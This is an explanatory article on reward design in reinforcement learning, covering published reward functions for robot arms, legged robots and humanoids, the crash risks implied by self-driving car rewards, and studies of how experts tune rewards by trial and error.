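Trott and colleagues tested the method on a maze for a moving point and on a U-shaped maze for a simulated four-legged robot. They compared it with the plain distance reward and with two methods for sparse rewards. Goal relabelling treats the place where a failed trial ended as if it had been the goal, and curiosity rewards the program for reaching situations that it predicted badly. The table shows how many of five runs ever found the goal:

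| Method | Point maze | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance reward | 0 | 0 |
| Distance reward with Sibling Rivalry | 5 | 5 |
| Goal relabelling | 1 | 3 |
| Curiosity | 1 | 2 |

Sibling Rivalry also learned the picture task, where goal relabelling did well too, and built most of the Minecraft structures accurately. The choice of distance still matters. In longer U-shaped mazes, where almost every point on the correct route scores worse than the trap, the method worked only if the set distance between the two trials was carefully chosen. It also needs pairs of complete trials with the same goal, which are quick to run in simulation but slow on a real arm. A designer who knows where the wall is could instead measure distance along the route around it.

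### Manipulation rewards today

Designers still write staged rewards, partly because the movement that should be rewarded can change during a task. In *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025), robots that carry an object to a goal earn reward for its height in the second stage and for lowering it in the fourth, so a single reward for height would not work for both. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* instead learns the stages from videos of experts, and its rewards match or beat hand-written ones on several difficult tasks. The method still needs a separate module to regulate grasping, as one of its protections against robots exploiting the reward.

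Other rewards add up several kinds of term. Narendra, Maribjonov and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, use one formula for simulated arms that pick up cubes, put them in place and open drawers:

reward = success + potential + events − effort − collision − time

| Term | How the program calculates it | Knowledge in it |
|---|---|---|
| Success | A bonus when the task is complete | What counts as success |
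| Potential | A weight times Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | How to measure progress |
| Events | Weighted signals for changes specific to the task | Which intermediate steps matter, and so often their order |
| Effort | Penalties for the squared size of the action and of the joint movement | The acceptable manner of moving, and the limits of the machine |
| Collision | A fixed penalty for hitting something | The limits of the machine and its surroundings |
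| Time | A fixed penalty per step | Finishing sooner is better |

The potential term leaves out the discount factor, while the return uses one of 0.99, so the arm receives a small reward for staying in a promising state. The time penalty counteracts this reward. Which is larger depends on the weights, and Narendra and colleagues don't report their values. Their trials last only 24 or 48 steps, which limits how much the arm could gain by waiting.

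A reward with all these terms does not help much if the robot cannot see what it needs to act on. When a wall hid the cube, an arm with only a camera picked it up 4% of the time. An arm that also had a continuously updated map of the objects and their relations succeeded 58% of the time. With the cube in plain view, the camera-only arm succeeded 71% of the time and the arm with the map 87%.

The size of a reward matters too, even when two rewards describe the same tasks. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) compares two generations of hand-written rewards for Meta-World, a widely used set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. The designers of the first generation wrote a reward for reaching, grasping and moving an object, then adapted it to the other tasks. For picking up and placing an object, this reward ranged from slightly below zero to about 1,200 per step. In the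 second generation, the reward for every task stayed between 0 and 10.

With the second generation of rewards, the success rates of three programs that each learned ten tasks at once rose from 71.4% to 84.9%, from 61.4% to 83.2% and from 26.2% to 73.6%. McLean and colleagues think that Q-values are easier to learn when the rewards for different tasks are of similar size. Because the change of rewards had gone undocumented, researchers had for several years compared programs trained with different sets of rewards, and credited the algorithms with differences that came partly from the rewards.

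## Legged robots: rewards for how to walk

A robot arm learning to stack bricks may practise for a long time before it receives any reward. A walking robot receives some from the start, because its task is usually to move at a commanded speed, and the program can measure at every time step how close it comes. The other reward terms make learning difficult because most are penalties for things like straining a motor, tilting the body or dragging a foot, and an untrained robot incurs more of them by trying to move than by standing still.

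### The terms of a walking reward

*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) trained a policy for ANYmal, a dog-sized, four-legged robot with three motors per leg. A person with a joystick commands a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate, and the policy chooses a target angle for each of the 12 joints. The researchers trained the policy entirely in simulation, then copied it to the real robot. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) trained another version of ANYmal to follow commands over slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles.

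The table compares their reward functions. The weights are per second, and "error" means the difference between the commanded and the actual value.

| What the term covers | Hwangbo and colleagues | Rudin and colleagues | Knowledge in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways speed | +10·K(4·error) | +exp(−error²/0.25) | What counts as success |
| Turning rate | +6·K(error) | +0.5·exp(−error²/0.25) | The same |
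| Posture | −0.4·tilt | −4·(vertical speed)² − 0.05·(rolling and pitching rate)² | The body should stay level and steady |
| Torque | −0.005·torque² | −0.00002·torque² | High torque wastes power and strains the motors |
| Joint movement | −0.03·speed² | −0.001·(speed² + acceleration²) | Legs should not thrash |
| Smoothness | −0.5·(change in torque)² | −0.25·(rate of change of target angles)² | Real motors cannot follow jerky commands |
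| Feet | In the air: −0.1·(0.07 m − height)²·foot speed. On the ground: −2·foot speed | +2·(time in the air − 0.5 s) | Feet should clear the ground, grip it and take long steps |
| Collisions | – | −0.001 for each knee, shin or toe that hits something | Only the soles should touch the ground |
| Falls | −1, and the trial ends | The trial ends | A fall can break the robot |

K is a bell-shaped function, written here so that a higher value is better:

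K(x) = 1 ÷ (eˣ + 2 + e⁻ˣ)

It equals 0.25 when the error is zero and shrinks towards zero as the error grows.

Only the first two rows describe the task. The others reflect the robot's limits and how people want it to move. For example, the reward for time in the air is there because longer steps look better. The smoothness penalty also encodes a limit of the simulator. Hwangbo and colleagues' model of the motors may miss very fast changes, so the penalty discourages the policy from making them.

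A reward term with a tiny weight can still matter, because the weight also has to account for the units of the quantity it multiplies. *MPC-Injection* (2026) uses a weight of −10 for falling and −0.0000003 for squared joint acceleration in its reward for a four-legged robot. If 12 joints each accelerate at 500 radians per second squared, the acceleration penalty is 0.9.

Designers can choose very different weights even for robots of the same make. The maximum reward for matching ANYmal's commanded speed is 2.5 in the first reward function and 1 in the second. Relative to these maximums, Hwangbo and colleagues' torque penalty is weighted 100 times as heavily as Rudin and colleagues'.

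Both robots learned to trot, moving diagonal pairs of legs together, although neither reward function specifies a gait. Rudin and colleagues often got policies with faults, such as a dragging leg or a body carried too high or too low, and had to adjust the reward weights before they had a policy fit for the real robot.

### Why a beginner stands still

The speed term that Rudin and colleagues used is still common. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) uses the same formula for several four-legged robots made by Unitree. If the command is to walk forward at 1 metre per second, the robot earns:

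| Actual speed (m/s) | Error (m/s) | Reward for speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.039 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

A robot that speeds up from a standstill to 0.1 metres per second gains only 0.021 in reward. The penalty for vertical speed, which has a weight of 4, cancels this gain if the body bobs up and down at just over 0.07 metres per second. At half the commanded speed, the robot could bob at almost 0.3 metres per second and still earn more than it would by standing still. The first clumsy attempts at walking therefore earn less than standing still, even though walking fairly well earns more.

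Random commands ease the problem because some of them are slow. If the command is 0.25 metres per second, a robot that speeds up from a standstill to 0.1 metres per second gains 0.135 in reward, more than six times as much as before. It can start by learning from the slow commands.

Hwangbo and colleagues found that low penalties on torque and joint speed produced unnatural movement, while high ones produced a robot that stood still. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) describes another four-legged robot, which was rewarded for keeping its feet on their previous targets and penalised for slipping. The reward needed a further term because the robot could otherwise earn the maximum for steady feet and smooth movement by staying in one place.

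A reward can also favour falling over. Suppose the speed term were a penalty of 1 point per second for each metre per second of error, and the command were 1 metre per second. A robot that stood still for a whole six-second trial would lose 6 points, while one that fell after one second would lose only 1, because the fall ends the trial. Hwangbo and colleagues chose their bell-shaped function to avoid this. With it, the speed term never drops below zero, however large the error, so a robot can't improve its speed score by ending the trial early.

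The other penalties can still make the total reward negative, and then the robot can again score higher by falling early. One solution is to penalize falling heavily. For Unitree's G1 humanoid, *Bridging the Gap* sets a weight of −200 on ending a trial early, compared with a weight of 1 for matching the commanded speed.

### Introducing the penalties gradually

Hwangbo and colleagues solved the standing problem by starting with weak penalties and strengthening them during training. They multiply every term except speed and turning by a factor k, which starts at 0.3 and changes after each update of the policy:

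k ← k^0.997

Since k is below 1, raising it to a power slightly below 1 makes it slightly larger. k reaches 0.41 after 100 updates, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. The robot first learns to follow commands, then learns to follow them with less effort and smoother movement. Hwangbo and colleagues advise choosing the starting value of k by watching the first hundred updates to see whether the robot tends to stand still.

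Later versions tie the penalties to the robot's progress instead of a fixed timetable. In *GeCCo* (2025), a legged robot learns to place its feet on a sequence of targets. The penalties start at zero and grow each time the robot moves up a level of difficulty. The robot moves up if it completes at least ten stages in a trial and down if it completes fewer than five. A trial also ends if the robot makes no progress for eight seconds, so standing still earns little.

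Another remedy is to replace any negative total with zero. LeggedGym-Ex, a training framework based on Rudin and colleagues' code, does this by default, according to its documentation (*legged robot config*). If a robot earns 0.04 for speed and incurs penalties of 0.30, it receives zero instead of −0.26, so it gains nothing by ending the trial. But a robot with a total of −0.05 also receives zero, so the reward no longer shows which of the two moved better. If every total is negative, every attempt receives zero and the no-reward phase returns.

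*CaT* (2024) replaces some penalties with a rule that scales down all of a robot's future rewards when it breaks a limit, by more for a worse violation. If a robot can expect 50 more points and a violation multiplies them by 0.9, it loses 5 points. This works only while the expected rewards are positive, because if they were negative, a violation would shrink the robot's expected loss.

Rudin and colleagues kept their penalties fixed and matched the difficulty of the terrain to each robot's performance. Their simulator contains square patches of terrain, 8 metres on a side, at increasing levels of difficulty. Across the levels, the height of stair steps increases from 5 to 20 centimetres and the angle of slopes from 0 to 25 degrees. A robot that walks off the edge of its patch moves up a level, and one that covers less than half the distance its command required moves down. Robots that finish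 the hardest level go back to a random one so that they keep training on varied terrain.

The policy could cross slopes and walk down stairs after 500 updates, and robots had reached the hardest level of every terrain after 1,000. In simulation, the finished policy almost always climbed 20-centimetre steps, which are close to the limit of what the robot's legs allow. Rudin and colleagues say that starting on easier terrain is essential.

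Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, measured the benefit of delaying penalties more directly. They split the reward into two parts:

reward = task reward + w·constraint reward

In the first phase, the program learns from the task reward alone. It switches to the full reward once the policy has scored well on the program's own Q-value estimates for a set number of steps. Each stored experience includes both rewards, so the program can reuse old experience after the switch.

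They tested this on standard simulated control tasks, with an added penalty for large actions, and on a simulated mobile robot that had to reach a goal smoothly at a set speed. The two phases helped more when w was larger. Programs that trained on the full reward from the start often learned only to satisfy the constraints. The two phases made less difference on tasks that were easy even with the constraints or too hard even without them.

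Freitag and colleagues reset parts of the program when the second phase began, to find out what carried over from the first. Discarding the stored experience changed little, so most of the benefit came from the trained networks. In effect, the first phase produces a pretrained policy that already moves, and training with the penalties then refines it.

### Choosing the weights

Even with a schedule, someone has to choose the final weights. Hwangbo and colleagues estimate that a person who knows both the task and reinforcement learning needs about two days to tune a reward for walking. A reward for getting up after a fall took about a week. Getting the robot to stand up was no harder than other tasks, but safety concerns, such as hard impacts and fast-swinging legs, were difficult to express as penalties, and the person tuning the reward had never used a real robot before.

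The total reward is a poor guide to whether new weights are better. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an AI agent ran repeated experiments to tune a four-legged robot's training. Raising the reward weights for following commands increased the average total from 153.0 to 174.1, partly because the same behaviour now earned more points, but the robot followed its commanded speed less accurately. Stronger stability penalties improved accuracy up to a weight of −10 but became destructive at −12.

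Good weights also depend on the learning algorithm. *FastTD3* (2025) reports that PPO and a faster off-policy method produced notably different gaits from the same reward. The designers then strengthened the penalties for the faster method. The discount factor can also affect how a robot moves. Hwangbo and colleagues' robot stood less naturally when they lowered it, which made later rewards count for less.

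Hints based on a potential function make reward weights easier to choose, as *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found for a running humanoid. But these hints cannot replace lasting penalties on torque or impact.

### Humanoids with few reward terms

Balancing is harder on two legs, so designers added terms to the reward. Rudin and colleagues applied their reward to Cassie, a two-legged robot, which walked only after they added a term for standing on one foot. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewards for humanoids often have more than 20 terms, which makes them hard to tune.

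Seo and colleagues, at Amazon's robotics laboratory, tried to train humanoids with fewer than ten reward terms. They reward the robot for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, lifting its feet to a suitable height and staying up. They penalise extreme joint angles, a leaning torso, abrupt commands, and feet that cross or point in different directions. They increase the penalties as the robot learns to stay up longer, which they say makes exploration considerably simpler.

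With this reward, two simulated humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, learned to walk in 15 minutes on one graphics processor. They walked on rough ground while the program pushed them every few seconds. Seo and colleagues then ran the policies on the real robots.

Some of the knowledge that other designers put into the reward is elsewhere in the program. The program encourages symmetrical walking by learning from mirrored copies of the robot's experience. It ends the trial if anything but a foot touches the ground, and it bases the range of each joint command on the joint's physical limits. The experiments show that a short reward can be enough, but they don't show how much time it saves, because they compare learning algorithms and their settings and never test this reward against a 20-term reward.

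Short rewards were also used earlier in simulation. *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion* (2018) trained simulated bodies with two, four and six legs using the same reward with slightly different weights. The reward had no terms specific to any one body. A penalty separate from the reward discouraged the policy from controlling the left and right limbs differently.

Menlo's *Reward Design*, which documents the walking reward for a humanoid called Asimov, lists 13 terms. Several of them correspond to a particular feature of the robot:

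| Feature of the robot | What the designers did |
|---|---|
| Its stance is narrow, so it tips sideways easily | Penalised rotation of the pelvis and angular momentum |
| Its ankles have a small range | Allowed the ankles to roll by 0.12 from their default angle, against 0.5 for the knees |
| Hard landings can damage it | Penalised foot forces above about 350 newtons |
| Its legs are light enough for quick steps | Rewarded time in the air, to prevent shuffling |

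Menlo's designers also left out a gait clock, a signal some programs use to set the rhythm of the steps, because they wanted the policy to find a gait that suited Asimov's ankles. They warn against rewarding behaviour that needs sensors, joint ranges or reaction speeds the real robot lacks.

Designers still add reward terms by hand for difficult ground. *SOLO* (2026) penalises a humanoid for placing a foot across an edge more than 5 centimetres high while moving forward. The penalty is heavier when the edge is under the toe or heel than when it is under the side of the foot. *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026) adds terms to a standard walking reward. It rewards the robot for stepping on successive stairs in order and for landing near the centre of a stepping stone, and penalises it for stepping off the side of the stairs or putting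 a foot through the front of a step, which a simulator can detect.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) combines a reward term with a filter that corrects unsafe actions during training. For a humanoid on stairs, the filter limits how fast the swinging foot can approach the front of the next step, and the limit tightens as the foot gets closer. The policy loses reward whenever its action needs correcting, so it learns to propose safe actions itself.

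They compared the two parts in a simpler simulation, where a moving point had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles:

| Training | Success with the filter on afterwards | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | – | 91.9% |
| Both | 99.0% | 92.7% |

A policy trained only with the filter depended on it. The reward term accounts for nearly all of the success without the filter, though adding the filter made learning faster and safer. On a real G1, a policy trained with both the reward term and the filter climbed 30-centimetre steps, while one trained without these changes caught its feet. The researchers had also changed the reward for lifting the feet and added a penalty on the swinging foot's force, so the safety method may not explain all of the improvement.

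### Rewards for copying human motion

A designer can reward a robot for copying an example of good movement instead of describing that movement term by term. In *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the company Figure says it rewards its humanoid for imitating recorded human walking, so that its heels land first, its toes push off and its arms swing in time with its legs. Other terms reward it for keeping to the commanded speed, using less power and withstanding pushes and rough ground. Figure does not publish the formulas or weights.

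*BeyondMimic* (2025) describes a widely used reward of this kind. At each time step, the program compares parts of the robot's body with the corresponding parts in the recording. *PHUMA* (2025) lists six matching terms from it, each with a weight of 0.5 or 1. The term for the position of the body parts has the same shape as the speed term for four-legged robots:

exp(−(average squared distance) ÷ 0.3²)

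If every part is 10 centimetres out of place, the robot earns 0.89. At 30 centimetres it earns 0.37, and at 60 centimetres 0.018. The other terms compare rotation, speed and rate of rotation in the same way.

*BeyondMimic* needs as few as three penalties besides these. *UniAct* (2025), which builds on the same method, mainly penalizes jerky commands, joints pushed past their limits, and contact between the surroundings and parts of the body other than the hands and feet. No term has to specify how high to lift a foot or how far to lean, because the recording already shows this. The remaining penalties mostly concern the robot itself, which a recording of a person cannot cover.

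Copying also makes standing still less rewarding. Seo and colleagues start each trial at a random point in the recording and end it if the robot strays too far from the recorded motion. A robot that stands still soon falls behind and loses most of its reward.

*MimicAll* (2026) trains different humanoids with the same reward, including its matching terms and weights, while each robot keeps its own motor limits and control settings. *MimicX* (2026) takes the motion from ordinary video and automates part of the tuning. After each stage of training, the program finds where the robot first failed and which body parts were furthest from the target motion. It then adjusts the reward weights and makes the robot practise the part where it failed more often.

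An exact recording is less useful when the robot has to respond to new commands. *LessMimic* (2026) therefore trains a neural network, called a discriminator, to judge whether the robot's movement resembles the recorded motion. If D is its score, the reward for style is:

1 − 0.25·(D − 1)²

Movement that looks like the recordings scores 1 and earns 1 point, and a score of −1 earns nothing. The robot can choose its own steps as long as they look natural. Separate terms reward it for following the commanded speed and penalise abrupt actions.

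### How much is due to the reward

The number of reward terms has changed much less than the training time:

| System | Robot | Reward terms | Training time | Result on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwangbo and colleagues | ANYmal, four legs | 8, plus a penalty for falling | About 4 hours | Walked for 5 minutes under random commands without failing |
| Rudin and colleagues | ANYmal C, four legs | 9 | Under 20 minutes | Climbed stairs, with speed limited to 0.6 m/s |
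| Seo and colleagues, walking | G1 and T1 humanoids | Fewer than 10 | 15 minutes | Walked on command |
| Menlo | Asimov humanoid | 13 | Not stated | Walked |
| Figure | Figure 02 humanoid | Not stated | A few hours | Ten robots walked using the same network |

Most of the gain in training speed came from faster simulators. Hwangbo and colleagues' program collected nine days of simulated practice in about four hours. Rudin and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots at once on a graphics processor and collected about 34 days of practice in under 20 minutes, which is about 45 times as fast. Their robot practised for longer in total, on harder terrain, so its reward did not reduce the amount of practice needed.

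Rudin and colleagues varied the number of simulated robots while keeping the reward and the amount of data per update constant. Training time fell almost in proportion as the number of robots increased to about 4,000. With too many robots, each took too few steps between updates for the program to learn from, and performance dropped sharply.

The learning algorithm also affects how long training takes. With the same short reward, Seo and colleagues' off-policy methods took much less time to learn walking than PPO, which struggled under strong, frequent pushes. *A Walk in the Park* (2022) reports that a real four-legged robot learned to walk in about 20 minutes without simulation, so basic walking does not require thousands of simulated copies of the robot.

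For transfer to a real robot, the accuracy of the simulation can matter more than the reward. ANYmal's motors act through springs and are very hard to model. Hwangbo and colleagues recorded less than four minutes of data from the real motors and trained a neural network to predict their torque. For comparison, they trained policies with two other motor models, one idealised and one based on engineering formulas, in otherwise identical training. Neither policy could take a single step on the real robot without falling. The policy trained with the network followed commands with an average speed error of 0.143 metres per second, compared with 0.231 for the best earlier controller, and used less torque.

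Menlo reports a similar experience with Asimov. Getting its policy to work on the real robot took better models of the motors and system delays, and sensor inputs closer to those of the real machine. Changes to the reward did not achieve this.

Randomised physics can also replace reward terms. Hwangbo and colleagues trained on 30 versions of the robot with slightly different masses and dimensions. Rudin and colleagues varied the friction of the ground, added sensor noise and pushed the robots every ten seconds to teach them a more stable stance. Because a robot loses reward whenever a push knocks it over, training favours a firm stance even without a reward term for it. Seo and colleagues found that varying the physics made copied motions more stable on the real G1, although *BeyondMimic* had kept such variation to a minimum.

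None of these experiments varies the reward, the simulator and the randomisation separately on one robot, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the success. The three factors also affect one another. Faster simulation, for example, speeds up learning and also helps designers find better rewards, because they can test more sets of weights. In the two days that Hwangbo and colleagues allow for tuning a reward, a designer who runs one training session after another can try 12 sets if each session takes four hours, or 144 if each takes 20 minutes.

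## Self-driving cars: what reward weights imply, and how experts choose them

Designers of walking robots adjust the reward weights until the robot walks well. Weights chosen this way can imply trade-offs that the designer never considered. These mostly concern efficiency and style for a walking robot, but for a self-driving car they include how often the car may crash.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, worked out what the reward weights in published research imply. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and examined ten closely. Nine of the ten did not fully describe the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a trip, so Knox and colleagues wrote to the researchers for the missing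 details.

### How many crashes a reward allows

Suppose a car earns 100 for arriving, −100 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. If it crashes with probability p, its average return from setting out is:

100·(1 − p) − 100·p = 100 − 200·p

This average is above zero whenever p is less than one half. A car that crashes on four trips out of ten averages 20 points per trip, so driving scores higher than staying parked. The designer may only have wanted a crash to be as bad as an arrival is good, without thinking about crash rates.

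The same sum gives the penalty C for any crash rate the designer is willing to accept. Driving and parking score the same when 100·(1 − p) = C·p, so C = 100·(1 − p)/p:

| Highest acceptable crash rate | Crash penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 trip in 2 | 100 |
| 1 trip in 10 | 900 |
| 1 trip in 1,000 | 99,900 |
| 1 trip in 1,000,000 | 99,999,900 |

The ratio between a penalty of 100 million and a reward of 100 is realistic, even though it looks far too large. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term of a driving reward in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $10, one death cancels out the benefit of 1.16 million trips.

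### What the published rewards imply

Knox and colleagues first compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked, which almost anyone would prefer. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return.

One of the seven reward functions came with CARLA, an open driving simulator. This function gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each kilometre per hour of speed gained. It deducts up to 2 points for driving on the pavement, up to 2 for driving in the wrong lane, and only 0.00002 for total collision damage. For a one-kilometre trip, Knox and colleagues calculate a return of 501 for crashing halfway, 0 for staying parked and 1,003 for arriving. The crashed car keeps the 500 points it earned for progress, just as a crashed bicycle keeps its progress points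 if its final potential is not zero.

The other two rewards scored the crash below staying parked, so Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk they allowed. One, for crossing an intersection, gives 1 for getting across and −10 for a crash, and deducts 0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful crossing earns 0.8 in total, a crash −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit −1. Because waiting also loses points, driving has a higher average return than waiting as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six. The stricter reward, for driving among pedestrians, allows about one collision per kilometre.

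For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk 16- and 17-year-olds crash in the United States. A car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as they do would be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine rewards.

These figures are rough. Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and distances, some of the routes were only tens of metres long, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where crashes injure no one. The teams that designed the rewards were also testing learning methods, mostly in simulation, rather than preparing cars for the road. But with a factor of 2,000, the estimates could be far off without changing the conclusion, and each team could have done the calculation in a few minutes.

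The comparison of crashing with parking is one of eight checks in the review. Failing any of the first five means that the reward has a flaw, while failing one of the last three is only a warning:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include hints without a guarantee that they are safe? | 13 of 19 rewards included hints. Of the 8 examined closely, none came with a guarantee |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
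| Does it accept too much risk? | All 9 did |
| Can the car exploit a loophole? | No disastrous cases. One racing car kept to the middle of the track when a better line was available |
| Does it leave out something that matters? | All 10 did, by the reviewers' own judgement |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | No count given |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
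| Is the description of the task incomplete? | 9 of 10 were |

The hints included rewards for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

A sensible measure of progress can still score outcomes in a way its designer would reject. Suppose a car earns points in proportion to how much of the route it completes. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway then scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out, although Knox and colleagues would rather use the second.

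The discount factor also affects how much a penalty influences the car's decisions. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* (2024), Knox considers a car that acts ten times a second with a discount factor of 0.99. An event 23 seconds away counts for a tenth of its value, and one 46 seconds away for a hundredth. A large crash penalty therefore has little influence on a decision that leads to a crash a minute later.

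*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also covers driving, agrees that researchers pay too little attention to designing the reward, and adds that the right trade-offs depend on the region, weather and road type.

### Why a realistic crash penalty makes learning hard

With a crash penalty of 100 million, a car that is still learning and crashes on half its trips averages a reward of about −50 million per trip. Halving its crashes raises the average to about −25 million, but staying parked earns zero. The learning program therefore learns to keep the car parked, which gives it no driving practice. Knox and colleagues point out that this is the correct choice, because the car is not yet safe enough to drive.

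A competent car has a different problem: it crashes too rarely for the program to learn from crashes. Suppose it crashes once in a million trips and the program updates the policy after every 10,000. About 99 batches in 100 contain no crash and average 100 points per trip. A batch with one crash averages about −9,900. Most updates therefore contain no information about crashes, and the few that do are enormous.

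Some programs limit the size of rewards to keep learning stable, which can undo the designer's choice. In Knox's example, the car gets a reward of 1 for arriving and −1,000,000 for a collision. If a program clips every reward to between −1 and 1, a collision subtracts only 1 point, and the car should again drive whenever it crashes on fewer than half its trips.

Knox and colleagues suggest two ways to keep a car driving while it is still learning: start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves, much as Hwangbo and colleagues strengthened the penalties for their walking robot. A car that crashes on one trip in ten still gains by driving if the penalty is below 900. Once the penalty reaches its true value, the program is learning the task the designer intended, but rare crashes are still just as hard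 to measure.

### How experts choose a reward

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) report in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that 92% of 24 surveyed reinforcement-learning practitioners had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They also ran an experiment in which they watched 30 people design a reward this way. The participants came from four US research universities. Seventeen were doctoral students, and the rest were mostly master's students and advanced undergraduates. All had used or studied reinforcement learning, but passing one in-depth course was enough to count as an expert.

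The task was Hungry Thirsty, a simple computer simulation with no robot. A character moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the character is not hungry.

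Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and the algorithm's settings. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have matched the task metric exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added hints. They typically wrote a reward, trained the character, looked at the result and changed the numbers, trying about four rewards each. Half of them explained at least one change by citing something they thought was wrong. Others guessed, like the participant who said of one number, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value."

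Most participants (83%) chose the numbers by ranking the four conditions from best to worst. One of them chose:

| Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | −0.35 |
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns up to 0.3 per step, even though the ranking looks reasonable. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. In a typical round, the character earns 10 points by eating for about ten steps before it gets thirsty. It then loses 9 points walking to the water and gains 2.7 walking back, if it happens not to get thirsty again on the way. The total is 3.7 points in 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step. The participant had judged each condition separately, but the program adds up the rewards over time. Only 30% of the participants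 mentioned that rewards accumulate.

If the program learned perfectly, 83% of the submitted rewards led to the right behaviour with food and water in neighbouring corners, but only 47% did with food and water in opposite corners. More than half of the participants had therefore written a reward that described the wrong task in at least some layouts. They had only four numbers to choose, far fewer than a designer faces with a car or a humanoid.

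### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues also tested whether a reward that works well with one learning program works well with another. They trained Q-learning on 5,196 rewards, changed one setting, trained it again, and compared how the rewards ranked on the task metric. Their measure of agreement is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement was between 0.04 and 0.12 when they changed the discount factor, which is partly expected because the discount factor can change which behaviour earns the most. But agreement was also just 0.11 when they changed the learning rate, which affects only how the program learns.

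They then trained four algorithms on 107 rewards that the participants had written. The agreement between any two algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Over all of training, one reward led to 232,055 steps without hunger with a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks, but only 107 with A2C, a policy-gradient method. The plain task metric was the best reward for both A2C and PPO.

Participants' own choices had the same weakness. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least in the easiest layout. Of these, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant replaced a reward that scored 138,092 with one that scored 1,031 on the same algorithm.

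Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, but the participants had not necessarily made a mistake. Their instructions were to find the best combination of reward, algorithm and settings, with a $10 bonus for the top ten, so a reward that suited only the chosen algorithm was a reasonable answer. Reusing such a reward with a different algorithm causes problems. If a team tunes a reward with its own algorithm and then tests a rival algorithm on it, the rival is at a disadvantage. The same problem arises when a team removes one part of its algorithm to see whether that part helps, because it tuned the reward with the part in place.

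### Stating the task and teaching a beginner

Designers usually use a single reward formula both to specify what they want and to train a robot that can't yet do it. These purposes can conflict. If the crash penalty correctly reflects the acceptable risk, a car early in training may learn not to drive at all.

Booth and colleagues advise writing the reward twice, once to define the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. The designer can then tune the second version without changing what counts as success, and can compare algorithms fairly on the first. Knox recommends plotting the returns from both versions during training. If the return from the second version, which includes hints, keeps rising while the task return falls, the robot is collecting the reward for hints at the expense of the task. A single combined curve would not show this.

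Many roboticists would reply that only the trained behaviour matters. If a robot walks well, few people care what its torque penalty implies about the value of electricity. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) states this view as a formula, which in simplified form is:

best reward = the R that maximises S( L(R) )

L(R) is the policy that a given learning program produces from the reward R, and S is a score for how well that policy behaves. If we judge a reward by this score, one that ranks a crash above staying parked is fine if the car trained on it drives safely.

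The formula still requires the designer to state separately what they want, as the score S. Both sides therefore agree that the training reward should not be the only measure of success, but they disagree about whether it also has to make sense by itself.

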